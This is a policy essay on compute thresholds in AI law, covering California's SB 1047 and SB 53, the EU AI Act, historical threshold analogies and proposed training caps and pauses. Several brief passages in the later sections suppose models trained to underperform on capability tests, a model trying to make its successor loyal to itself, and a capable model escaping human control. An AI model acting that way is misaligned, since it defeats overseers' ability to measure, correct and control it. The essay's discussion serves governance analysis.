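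Evidence suggests that these mistakes are becoming more common. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* finds that compute as a proxy "has been steadily breaking down". Pre-training used to account for 90 to 99% of training compute, but developers now rely heavily on other methods, which the rules often don't count. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for individual models work less well when more progress comes from "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't depend on a better underlying model.

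This supports the critics better than the general complaint that compute is imperfect. A threshold that worked like X in 2023 may be moving towards Y. Still, neither source concludes that frontier AI should go without oversight. Goemans and colleagues want governance to cover the improvements that model-level rules miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan share their doubts about models as a target, but would regulate companies. Either change would replace or extend a poor threshold without requiring a legislature to stop work on a law.

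### Who would repair a flawed law?

Ten days before Newsom's veto, the Los Angeles Times published Herbert Lin's *California’s AI safety bill is under fire*. Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, accepted that the objections to SB 1047 were "not frivolous" and that the bill probably needed more amendments. He wanted Newsom to sign it anyway and invite its opponents to help correct it. Companies that oppose a bill have a strong reason to help fix it once it binds them, but little reason to negotiate after a veto has given them what they want.

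The incentive that Lin describes is real, but it works mostly in one direction. A company will work hard to correct a rule that covers its harmless models or demands useless paperwork, but it won't usually ask the legislature to cover a dangerous model that the law misses. Companies already under the law may want it to cover their competitors too, but those competitors will resist. Lin's argument therefore does much more to explain how a law would come to cover fewer harmless models than how it would come to cover more dangerous ones.

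Companies may also negotiate before a law exists, if they think it is likely to pass. By Lin's own account, Anthropic asked for specific changes to the bill SB 1047, and the legislature made many of them. Most other AI companies seem to have opposed it outright, which supports his suspicion that they wanted no mandatory rules. But the veto didn't end the matter, as he had feared it would. California passed SB 53, a milder law, the next year with Anthropic's support. New York's quick revision of its own AI law shows that legislators can fix a law soon after passing it, but dropping distilled models from that law didn't make it better at identifying dangerous models.

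A legislature that gives officials the power to update a threshold doesn't have to rely on its opponents to repair it. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect a law without it to stop covering the intended systems by default. This is a large concession from defenders of imperfect thresholds, because it means an acceptable error can soon become unacceptable. The final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates to its definition except an adjustment for inflation, so Lin's repairs would have required another act of the legislature.

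Arnold and Bernardo think that legislators leave out update powers mainly because companies want predictable rules, politicians fear that agencies will overreach, and the agencies may lack expertise. Reviews on a fixed timetable would help make the rules predictable, and funding and outside experts would help with the lack of expertise. To prevent overreach, a law could include a purpose clause, for example one that lets officials extend the law only to the most advanced models in some field or to models that substantially increase a named risk. That would address much of the worry that officials could lower a threshold to include ordinary startups.

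They also suggest ways to remove harmless models from oversight without moving the threshold. Officials could exempt a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk, or one that people have stopped using. They could also require smaller developers to report on their models without running the same evaluations as large developers. These measures would reduce the burden of covering too many models, but they depend on officials having the time and confidence to use them.

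### The bank below the line

Arnold and Bernardo observe that governments use imperfect thresholds everywhere, but we can't judge from this how well the thresholds work. Three American examples illustrate some of what can go wrong. They are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often things go wrong.

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Some observers thought the new bank rules went too far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. A law enacted on 24 May 2018 raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve applied a weaker form of the standards to those banks.

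Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before. The authorities feared the panic would spread, so they guaranteed even uninsured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

In its own review, published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's managers for "a textbook case of mismanagement". But it also found that raising its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018 had delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had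 to act. It would have passed under the reduced requirement for banks of its kind, which did not yet apply to it.

The old threshold might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's review, which conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure", though they would probably have made it more resilient. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the central bank blamed the 2018 reform when it should have blamed inflation and its own tightening of financial conditions. The Federal Reserve was judging itself, so it had a motive to share the blame with Congress, but it was also frank about its supervisors' failings.

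The bank's size was only a rough guide to its fragility. It depended on large, uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors, who could all withdraw at once, and it had put most of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. Congress had kept size as the proxy and raised the threshold to spare banks a burden. Such revisions are likely when most of the pressure comes from people who think a law covers too much.

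Crossing a threshold still brought the bank more attention, although that attention came late. About eight people had supervised it as a smaller bank, and the Federal Reserve expanded the team to 20 in 2021. That November, the team issued six findings about how the bank managed its access to cash. But they kept collecting evidence when they should have forced the bank to act, an approach the review called "too deliberative". They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it. An AI threshold can likewise select the right company and still achieve little if regulators wait too long for proof.

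### The computer limit that kept rising

American controls on computer exports became outdated much faster. From January 1996, companies needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia if it could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. President Clinton raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by January 2001. President Bush raised it to 190,000 million a year later, 27 times the 1996 figure. For part of this period, Congress required a 180-day delay before each increase took effect, while manufacturers kept selling faster machines.

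Without these increases, the controls would soon have covered ordinary business computers. Being able to update the limit corrected much of the over-inclusion, though always with a delay. It couldn't correct the under-inclusion, because wherever the limit was set, buyers could connect many computers that were each below it and get the computing power of a much larger one. The government finally replaced the measure itself in 2006.

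This example suggests that a flawed rule isn't always better than none. For several years the controls did little good, while exporters had to apply for licences and risked losing sales. But the government could fix the controls without giving them up. Officials might have replaced the measure sooner if Congress had let them change it as easily as the number.

### The hiring law that employers applied to themselves

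New York City's law on hiring algorithms, enforced since July 2023, has the opposite problem. Employers that use automated tools to screen applicants must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

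For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools didn't influence decisions enough to count, but outsiders couldn't tell which explanation applied to a given employer.

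This is a better criterion in principle than the number of employees or the price of the software, because what matters is how much an algorithm affects who gets a job. But it let most employers publish nothing without having to explain why. It also made the law hard to fix, because the city can't tell whether to widen the definition or enforce the existing one without knowing who uses which tools. Employers published 18 audits, which may be more than they would have without the law, but an applicant who sees no notice may wrongly assume that no algorithm was involved.

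This supports Hammond's preference for a simple proxy. Compute is a less direct measure of what matters, but a developer can tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Governments still rely on developers to report their own figures. But a developer who underreports its compute has made a false statement, which billing records or a whistleblower could expose, while an employer who decides that its software plays only a minor part in hiring may just have a different opinion.

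## What have AI safety advocates proposed, and how do they defend the flaws?

The laws that Hammond, Lin, and Arnold and Bernardo defend would mostly require developers to test their models, report on them or follow safety plans. Many AI safety advocates want more, and have proposed pauses in training and treaties against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. These proposals also need a line between what developers may and may not do. Most of the advocates base it on compute, and they openly acknowledge that this measure is crude.

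### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, which didn't specify how to measure a system's power.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and critics complained that nobody knew what that phrase meant. Nine days after the letter, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. It didn't suggest a number. Elsewhere, it described the pause as covering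 models "larger than GPT-4", which could also refer to the number of parameters.

This vagueness did little harm to a voluntary appeal, because only a few companies could train such models and they knew the appeal applied to them. It would have been a serious problem for a moratorium, because a government would have had to show that a company was training a forbidden model before anyone could test the model. Even a rule based on compute would have had to rely on an outside estimate, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

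### Licences and bans in A Narrow Path

Later plans were more specific. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI above a set amount of compute. In 2024, Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* as a plan to prevent superintelligence for two decades through national laws and a treaty. The plan would use compute thresholds to determine which developers need a licence, require developers to justify that their systems are safe, and directly prohibit some dangerous capabilities, such as self-improvement.

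Combining these rules makes the flaws in the compute thresholds less serious. A developer who built self-improving AI with very little compute might not need a licence but would still be breaking the law. However, a regulator that mainly inspects licensed developers might not notice. ControlAI still wants a treaty. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

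### Counting all the compute

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps on compute in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would ban AI outputs that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce, and AI systems that run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The second cap is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 operations per second. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second.

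Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy. He uses it because countries that don't trust each other need a limit they can check, and the necessary chips are scarce, expensive and made by very few companies. Manufacturers could also build in controls that make the chips stop unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. He concedes that better algorithms may require a lower limit or eventually make compute irrelevant, and that faster chips will make the speed cap apply to smaller and smaller clusters. An international agency could change the limits, and he thinks even a cap that eventually stops working would provide valuable time.

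He also tries to fix how regulators count compute. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes refinement, the preparation of training data, and the training of any larger model whose outputs it learned from. In the earlier example, a model needs only 3 × 10^24 FLOP because its developer distilled it from one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre would count both, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, so distillation would no longer bring a model under the threshold.

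The drawback is that some harmless models would have huge totals. If a company trained a small translation model on the outputs of two unrelated large models that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP each, its total would be over 1.2 × 10^27, making it illegal even though both large models were legal.

Aguirre doubts that a compute cap would prevent AI capable of serious disruption unless the cap was quite low. He would therefore also impose the strictest liability on systems below the caps that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and require the authorities to approve their developers' safety plans before training. This brings back the problem of determination time, because nobody knows for certain how autonomous or intelligent a model will be until it exists.

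### Using evaluations to move the line

In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* set out how governments could build a "pause button" that stops training runs above a compute limit. The paper rejects capability evaluations as the trigger because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Advanced AI lacks a long record of past failures like the one aviation regulators can use to estimate risks.

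Evaluations would instead help keep the compute limit up to date. The paper concedes that more efficient algorithms would soon make any fixed limit obsolete, so a panel of experts would meet regularly to revise it. The panel would track how much compute models need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP and a new model matched last year's best with a fifth of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

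This is much easier for evaluations than identifying dangerous models, because the tests only have to show that developers are getting more from the same compute, not whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. But the panel would always react late. A developer with a more efficient method could use it in a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP before anyone lowered the limit. Developers would also have a reason to hide such methods, since revealing them would tighten the rules. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin until evaluations improve, which would mean forbidding more harmless models.

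### MIRI's low cap

The following month, Barnett and Scher, with their MIRI colleague Abecassis, listed the tools that governments would need to halt dangerous AI development. They rated compute thresholds as ready to use, but thought measurable capability thresholds would take significant effort to put into practice. They also described a worldwide halt to making new AI chips, which wouldn't require anyone to decide which models were dangerous. Rival countries could check for themselves whether chip factories had stopped. But a halt would deprive harmless projects of chips, and it might come too late if the world already had enough chips to build dangerous AI.

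In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so they add limits that inspectors can check:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
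- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- People may keep using models that existed before the treaty, but may not spend more than 10^23 FLOP on refining one.
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in monitored facilities. In 2025, that many cost about $500,000.

MIRI's proposed cap on training is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it. MIRI doesn't think existing models are dangerous in the relevant sense, so it knows the cap would forbid some harmless ones.

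Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They propose limiting compute instead, which they call "an available proxy". Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take either. In a post explaining the limits, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

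The analogy represents the uncertainty fairly but understates the harm that stopping could do. A driver who brakes too early loses a few minutes, while this treaty might last for decades and deprive people of benefits that better models could have brought, perhaps including new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their defence of the cap therefore depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

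They also set the cap low to allow for progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI guesses would take one or two years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 a year, a 10^24 FLOP training run two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. At a factor of 16, the equivalent would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap could therefore be fairly permissive by the time it applies, even if it looks extreme when negotiators draft it.

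A cap on training compute can't stay effective for decades if methods keep improving, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable, and allow medium-sized training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Needing these restrictions is a major drawback of using compute as the proxy, because a cap on measured capability would not have to be lowered whenever someone found a better algorithm.

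The treaty's technical head could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The vetoes would protect both countries from a rogue official, but either government could also block a higher cap even if researchers showed it was safe.

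Some readers who sympathized with the plan objected to its compute cap. One commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the cap is far below the EU's and California's thresholds, so politicians may dismiss it as extreme. The commenter suspected that political feasibility had determined those existing thresholds, and a MIRI researcher largely agreed. Another commenter thought that only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to build superintelligence. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so in that case the world would need a plan that didn't depend on a compute limit.

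### Four ways to slow the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with proposals that the United States could adopt on its own. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the group worked out in about a week and calls tentative.

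The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies could sell access to their existing models but couldn't make their best models, including internal ones, more capable. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Companies could still prepare training data for use after the pause and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

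Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety, which would leave 5,000 for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures. The company would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise a "customer" could do part of the company's training work.

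Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The AI Futures Project would avoid that judgment by making companies publish the results, and most of the code, from research done on the share of chips set aside for safety. A company that used those chips to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work, and its competitors could use the results. However, companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5% and exempting some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design.

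Another weakness of a fixed share is that the limit rises as the company grows. If the company went from 100,000 chips to a million, the number it could use to make its models more capable would rise from 5,000 to 50,000. To deal with problems like this, the government could measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares. The AI Futures Project recommends such measurements, though it acknowledges that companies might train their models to do badly on the tests.

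Instead of minimum shares, the government could limit which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow companies down most when AI is improving fastest. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measurements suggested in late 2026, a nine-month-old model can do tasks about 18% as long as a new one. If the length doubles only once a year, the figure is about 60%. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore mind the rule less. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks is manageable with practice.

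The AI Futures Project calls the pause, the compute shares and the age limit "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. All three slow progress, but slower progress isn't always safer. If a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, working more slowly would probably help, but the company should stop using the model until it has fixed the problem. Fixed compute shares would also gain most of their extra time while AI was still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

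The group would ideally set a ceiling on risk itself. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and could require every company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could meet the requirement by using a safer but less efficient design, watching its models more closely, or giving someone the authority to shut down a misbehaving one. If it had strong evidence of safety, it could keep making its models more capable.

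Even under this ceiling, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach a total risk of about 40% in 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). The AI Futures Project concedes that this is enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose the 1% figure by guessing how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own while staying ahead of China. A law that measured exactly what matters would still need a numerical limit, and the choice of limit would depend on politics as well as science.

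### Why start with the crudest option?

The AI Futures Project would introduce the options roughly in order of difficulty, using either the compute shares or the age limit but not both. It thinks the government could order a pause now with almost no preparation, but it would consider skipping the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away. It thinks a risk ceiling, by contrast, needs competent assessors and a method they can defend. METR's published risk report on several companies gave no numerical estimates of the kind a ceiling would require.

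This order makes sense if time is short, but it combines the crudest measure with the heaviest restriction. A company whose next model would have been safe would still have to stop training. The group answers that the pause is only a stopgap until the government can let training resume. That defense is convincing only if officials prepare the replacement, and the group urges them to start testing the options and the necessary audits immediately.

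The group is confident that aggressive slowing should start at about the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. This is itself a capability threshold, and it is hard to observe. Team members' median forecasts for when AI will reach it range from 2027 to 2030. They acknowledge that by the time everyone agreed AI had reached it, AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones. They disagree about whether aggressive slowing today would do much good, but all of them would begin moderate slowing now to gain experience.

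A pause by one country also can't last long. Hanson pointed out that strict limits in general let others catch up while the leaders stand still. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months.

### Why the best option is easier to abuse

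The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options but also the most vulnerable to a malicious government. Because risk estimates depend on judgment, officials who wanted to punish a company that had criticized them could favour assessors who would rate it as dangerous, and the company could not prove that the rating was biased. A company could also press assessors to play down its risks. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare its records with the rule.

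This is a stronger defence of crude proxies than saying that nothing better is available. It is a reason to keep a proxy even after a more accurate criterion exists, at least until people trust the institution that would apply the new one. It also weakens the case for delaying regulation, because the more accurate criterion might require judgments that are easier to corrupt.

However, an equal rule can affect companies unequally. A company with millions of customers might meet a 70% minimum without changing much, while a research company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. A government that disliked the research company could choose the percentage for that reason. The effect would at least be visible in the published rule, which the company could challenge in court or in the press.

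### Compute used after training

Some people who favour limits on AI worry that rules on training don't cover the gains from compute used afterwards. Barnett and colleagues treat the powers to limit training, refinement and use as separate, because limiting training does little once a dangerous model exists.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues covers the first two by capping training at 10^24 FLOP and the refining of older models at 10^23. But its definition of refinement leaves out methods that don't change the model's parameters, so the caps wouldn't stop someone from making an existing model run for much longer on each answer. A cap on training may even encourage this, since companies that can't train larger models will look for other uses for their chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the shift towards inference could undermine their plan, but they expect the treaty would probably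 still work if governments adopted it soon. They also warn that controls on use would be more invasive.

Aguirre's caps deal with this better because they count the compute that goes into each output and limit how fast a system runs. The AI Futures Project's 70% rule would also leave companies fewer chips for running models on their own research. Both plans differ from the usual compute threshold, which is a single number for training, and would need much closer monitoring than one report from the developer after a training run.

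### Most of these lines are caps

Some of the plans include reporting or approval rules, but in each of them the most important line marks what companies may not do.

| Proposal | Lighter duties | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | None | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences that depend on compute | Superintelligence, for two decades, and AI that improves itself |
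| Keep the Future Human | Reports from 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^27 FLOP in total, or 10^20 FLOP per second |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Checks on who buys and uses chips | Training above a limit that experts revise |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and refining older models above 10^23 |
| AI Futures Project | Access for auditors | Improving frontier models during a pause, and later breaking the limit on compute shares, model age or risk |

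A cap can't be defended the way an initial filter usually is, on the grounds that covering a harmless model costs little, because a cap stops the harmless models it covers. Suppose a cap stops 1,000 models, one of which is dangerous, and each of the others would have been worth $200 million to its users. The cap costs those users about $200 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the dangerous model would have done at least that much damage. A pandemic could easily cause that much damage, and human extinction certainly would, but most of the harms that AI laws address would not.

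Advocates of caps therefore need a further argument. Scher and colleagues think that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control, so examining it after training may be too late. If they are right, an initial filter would not be enough, because developers would have to build the dangerous model before anyone could examine it. The argument is much weaker for a model whose main danger is criminal use, because a developer could test it in a secure facility and decide not to release it.

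Uncertainty about the right number also matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. Aguirre's cap and the one from Scher and colleagues differ by a factor of 1,000, and most frontier models of 2025 fall between them. If these were reporting thresholds, choosing the lower one would make many developers fill in forms unnecessarily. With a cap, the choice determines whether companies may train new frontier models at all.

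Exceptions can reduce the harm from a cap that is too low. Scher and colleagues would let officials approve larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and people could keep using existing models. A critic who thinks compute is too crude a measure to justify a ban at 10^24 FLOP could still support Aguirre's reporting rule at 10^25.

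## What happened when lawmakers acted on flawed thresholds, and when they waited?

No government has adopted any of these caps. The thresholds that lawmakers have enacted trigger reports, tests and safety plans, and enough time has passed to see what followed some of them. California put off its law for a year, the EU went ahead, and the US federal government set a threshold and then dropped it. These few cases differ in more than timing, but they offer some evidence on whether waiting leads to a better threshold and whether lawmakers who act early fix theirs later.

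### California waited a year

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its milder successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* goes through that bill's near-final text clause by clause. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains the later law as it now applies.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
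| Model threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Company test | None | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Duties before training | Cybersecurity, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | None tied to the start of training |
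| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of such harm | No general duty of care |
| Publication | Safety plan and test results, with redactions | A report on each new model, and a safety framework from large developers |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
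| Fines | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

A year after SB 1047, SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but changed the duties a great deal. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a disaster. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do and report serious incidents. Its fines are also much smaller. If a model trained with $100 million of compute had caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

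The two bills also cover somewhat different companies. Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue spends $140 million on compute for a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have applied in full. Under SB 53, the startup only has to publish a report on the model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. Now suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, the compute would cost about $84 million. SB 1047 would therefore have exempted the company, but SB 53 applies in full.

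Cases like the second would have become more common under SB 1047, because $100 million buys more computing every year. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP figure but not the dollar figure. Once 10^26 FLOP cost less than $100 million, lowering the FLOP figure would not have covered any more models, since a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million. As Mowshowitz points out, the agency could in effect only have raised the threshold. SB 53 has no cost test, so its threshold doesn't rise as computing gets cheaper.

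SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about how to count compute, which is the best evidence that waiting improved the threshold itself. SB 53's definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. That matters for reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI had previewed only weeks before the veto of SB 1047. That bill treated fine-tuning separately, partly to decide when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for it.

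However, SB 53 does nothing about the dangerous smaller models that Newsom cited in his veto. Of the ten hypothetical models in the first section, both bills would cover I and J but miss the dangerous models B, D and H. Newsom may still have been consistent, because a threshold that is too crude for a duty of care with heavy fines can be good enough for a duty to disclose. But legislators could have written lighter duties in 2024 without waiting for better evidence.

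The delay produced Bommasani and colleagues' study and a bill with wider support. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the first bill "heavy-handed" and the second a better first step. But the delay also left California without rules on frontier AI for about a year longer. Nobody has linked an AI model to a disaster in that year on the scale that either bill was meant to prevent, so the delay may have done little harm, though Newsom couldn't have known that when he vetoed the first bill.

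### A yearly review

SB 53 includes a process for correcting its own definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- comments from researchers, companies and the public
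- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to apply the definitions, and whether outsiders can check the result

The last two points closely match the questions Bommasani and colleagues wanted legislators to ask about any threshold, so their study probably influenced the law even though the compute figure stayed the same.

The department does not seem to have published its first report. It stopped accepting comments at the end of May 2026, and in August the state's register of official reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed a due date but no filing.

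The threshold will be 15 months old when the report is due. The Reason Foundation warns that it will become a worse measure of the capabilities it was meant to capture, because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could by then match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 5 × 10^25. At the faster rate in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, about 1.1 × 10^25 would be enough. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and the Reason Foundation is unsure whether legislators will listen.

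The department may also recommend a change that would exempt a larger number of dangerous models. Its task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As training runs grow, this gives the department a reason to raise the threshold, even if some of the newly exempt models are still dangerous. The National Law Review tells businesses that the definitions will likely expand, but they could also narrow.

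### The European Union acted

The EU adopted a crude threshold in 2024 but let officials use other evidence too. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Officials can also judge them with benchmarks and other technical tools.

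A presumption can be wrong in a particular case, so the developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. Article 52 of the Act lets the Commission reject arguments that are not sufficiently supported. The developer of F, the harmless chatbot in the earlier example, could use this procedure to avoid the extra duties.

The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate D, the compact model skilled at cyberattack. It would have more trouble designating B, which only designs biological sequences, because this part of the Act applies only to general-purpose models.

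The Commission does not appear to have announced any such designation. This could mean that no model below the threshold has warranted one, or that the Commission lacks the staff to find out. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test them.

The Commission also had to wait a year before it could enforce the duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025. Newman (2026) reported in *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says* that the Commission was still in talks in May 2026 to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A better threshold would not have given officials more power to demand that access.

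The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, can now request documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A 2026 regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets out how independent experts can evaluate models for the Commission.

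The Commission was quick to use its powers, asking more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures in late August 2026. In October, it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't mean that any company broke the law, but they show that a regulator can start asking questions before it has a good threshold.

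### Did the EU repair its line?

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. It says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to make these changes. The Commission drafts and adopts these acts itself, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

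In July 2025, before the duties began, Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission promised to brief member states in September.

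In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models. One covered compute thresholds, and others covered capabilities, benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. The following February, the Commission prioritized a review of the compute threshold for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But improving the criteria could have done more to catch dangerous models that use little compute.

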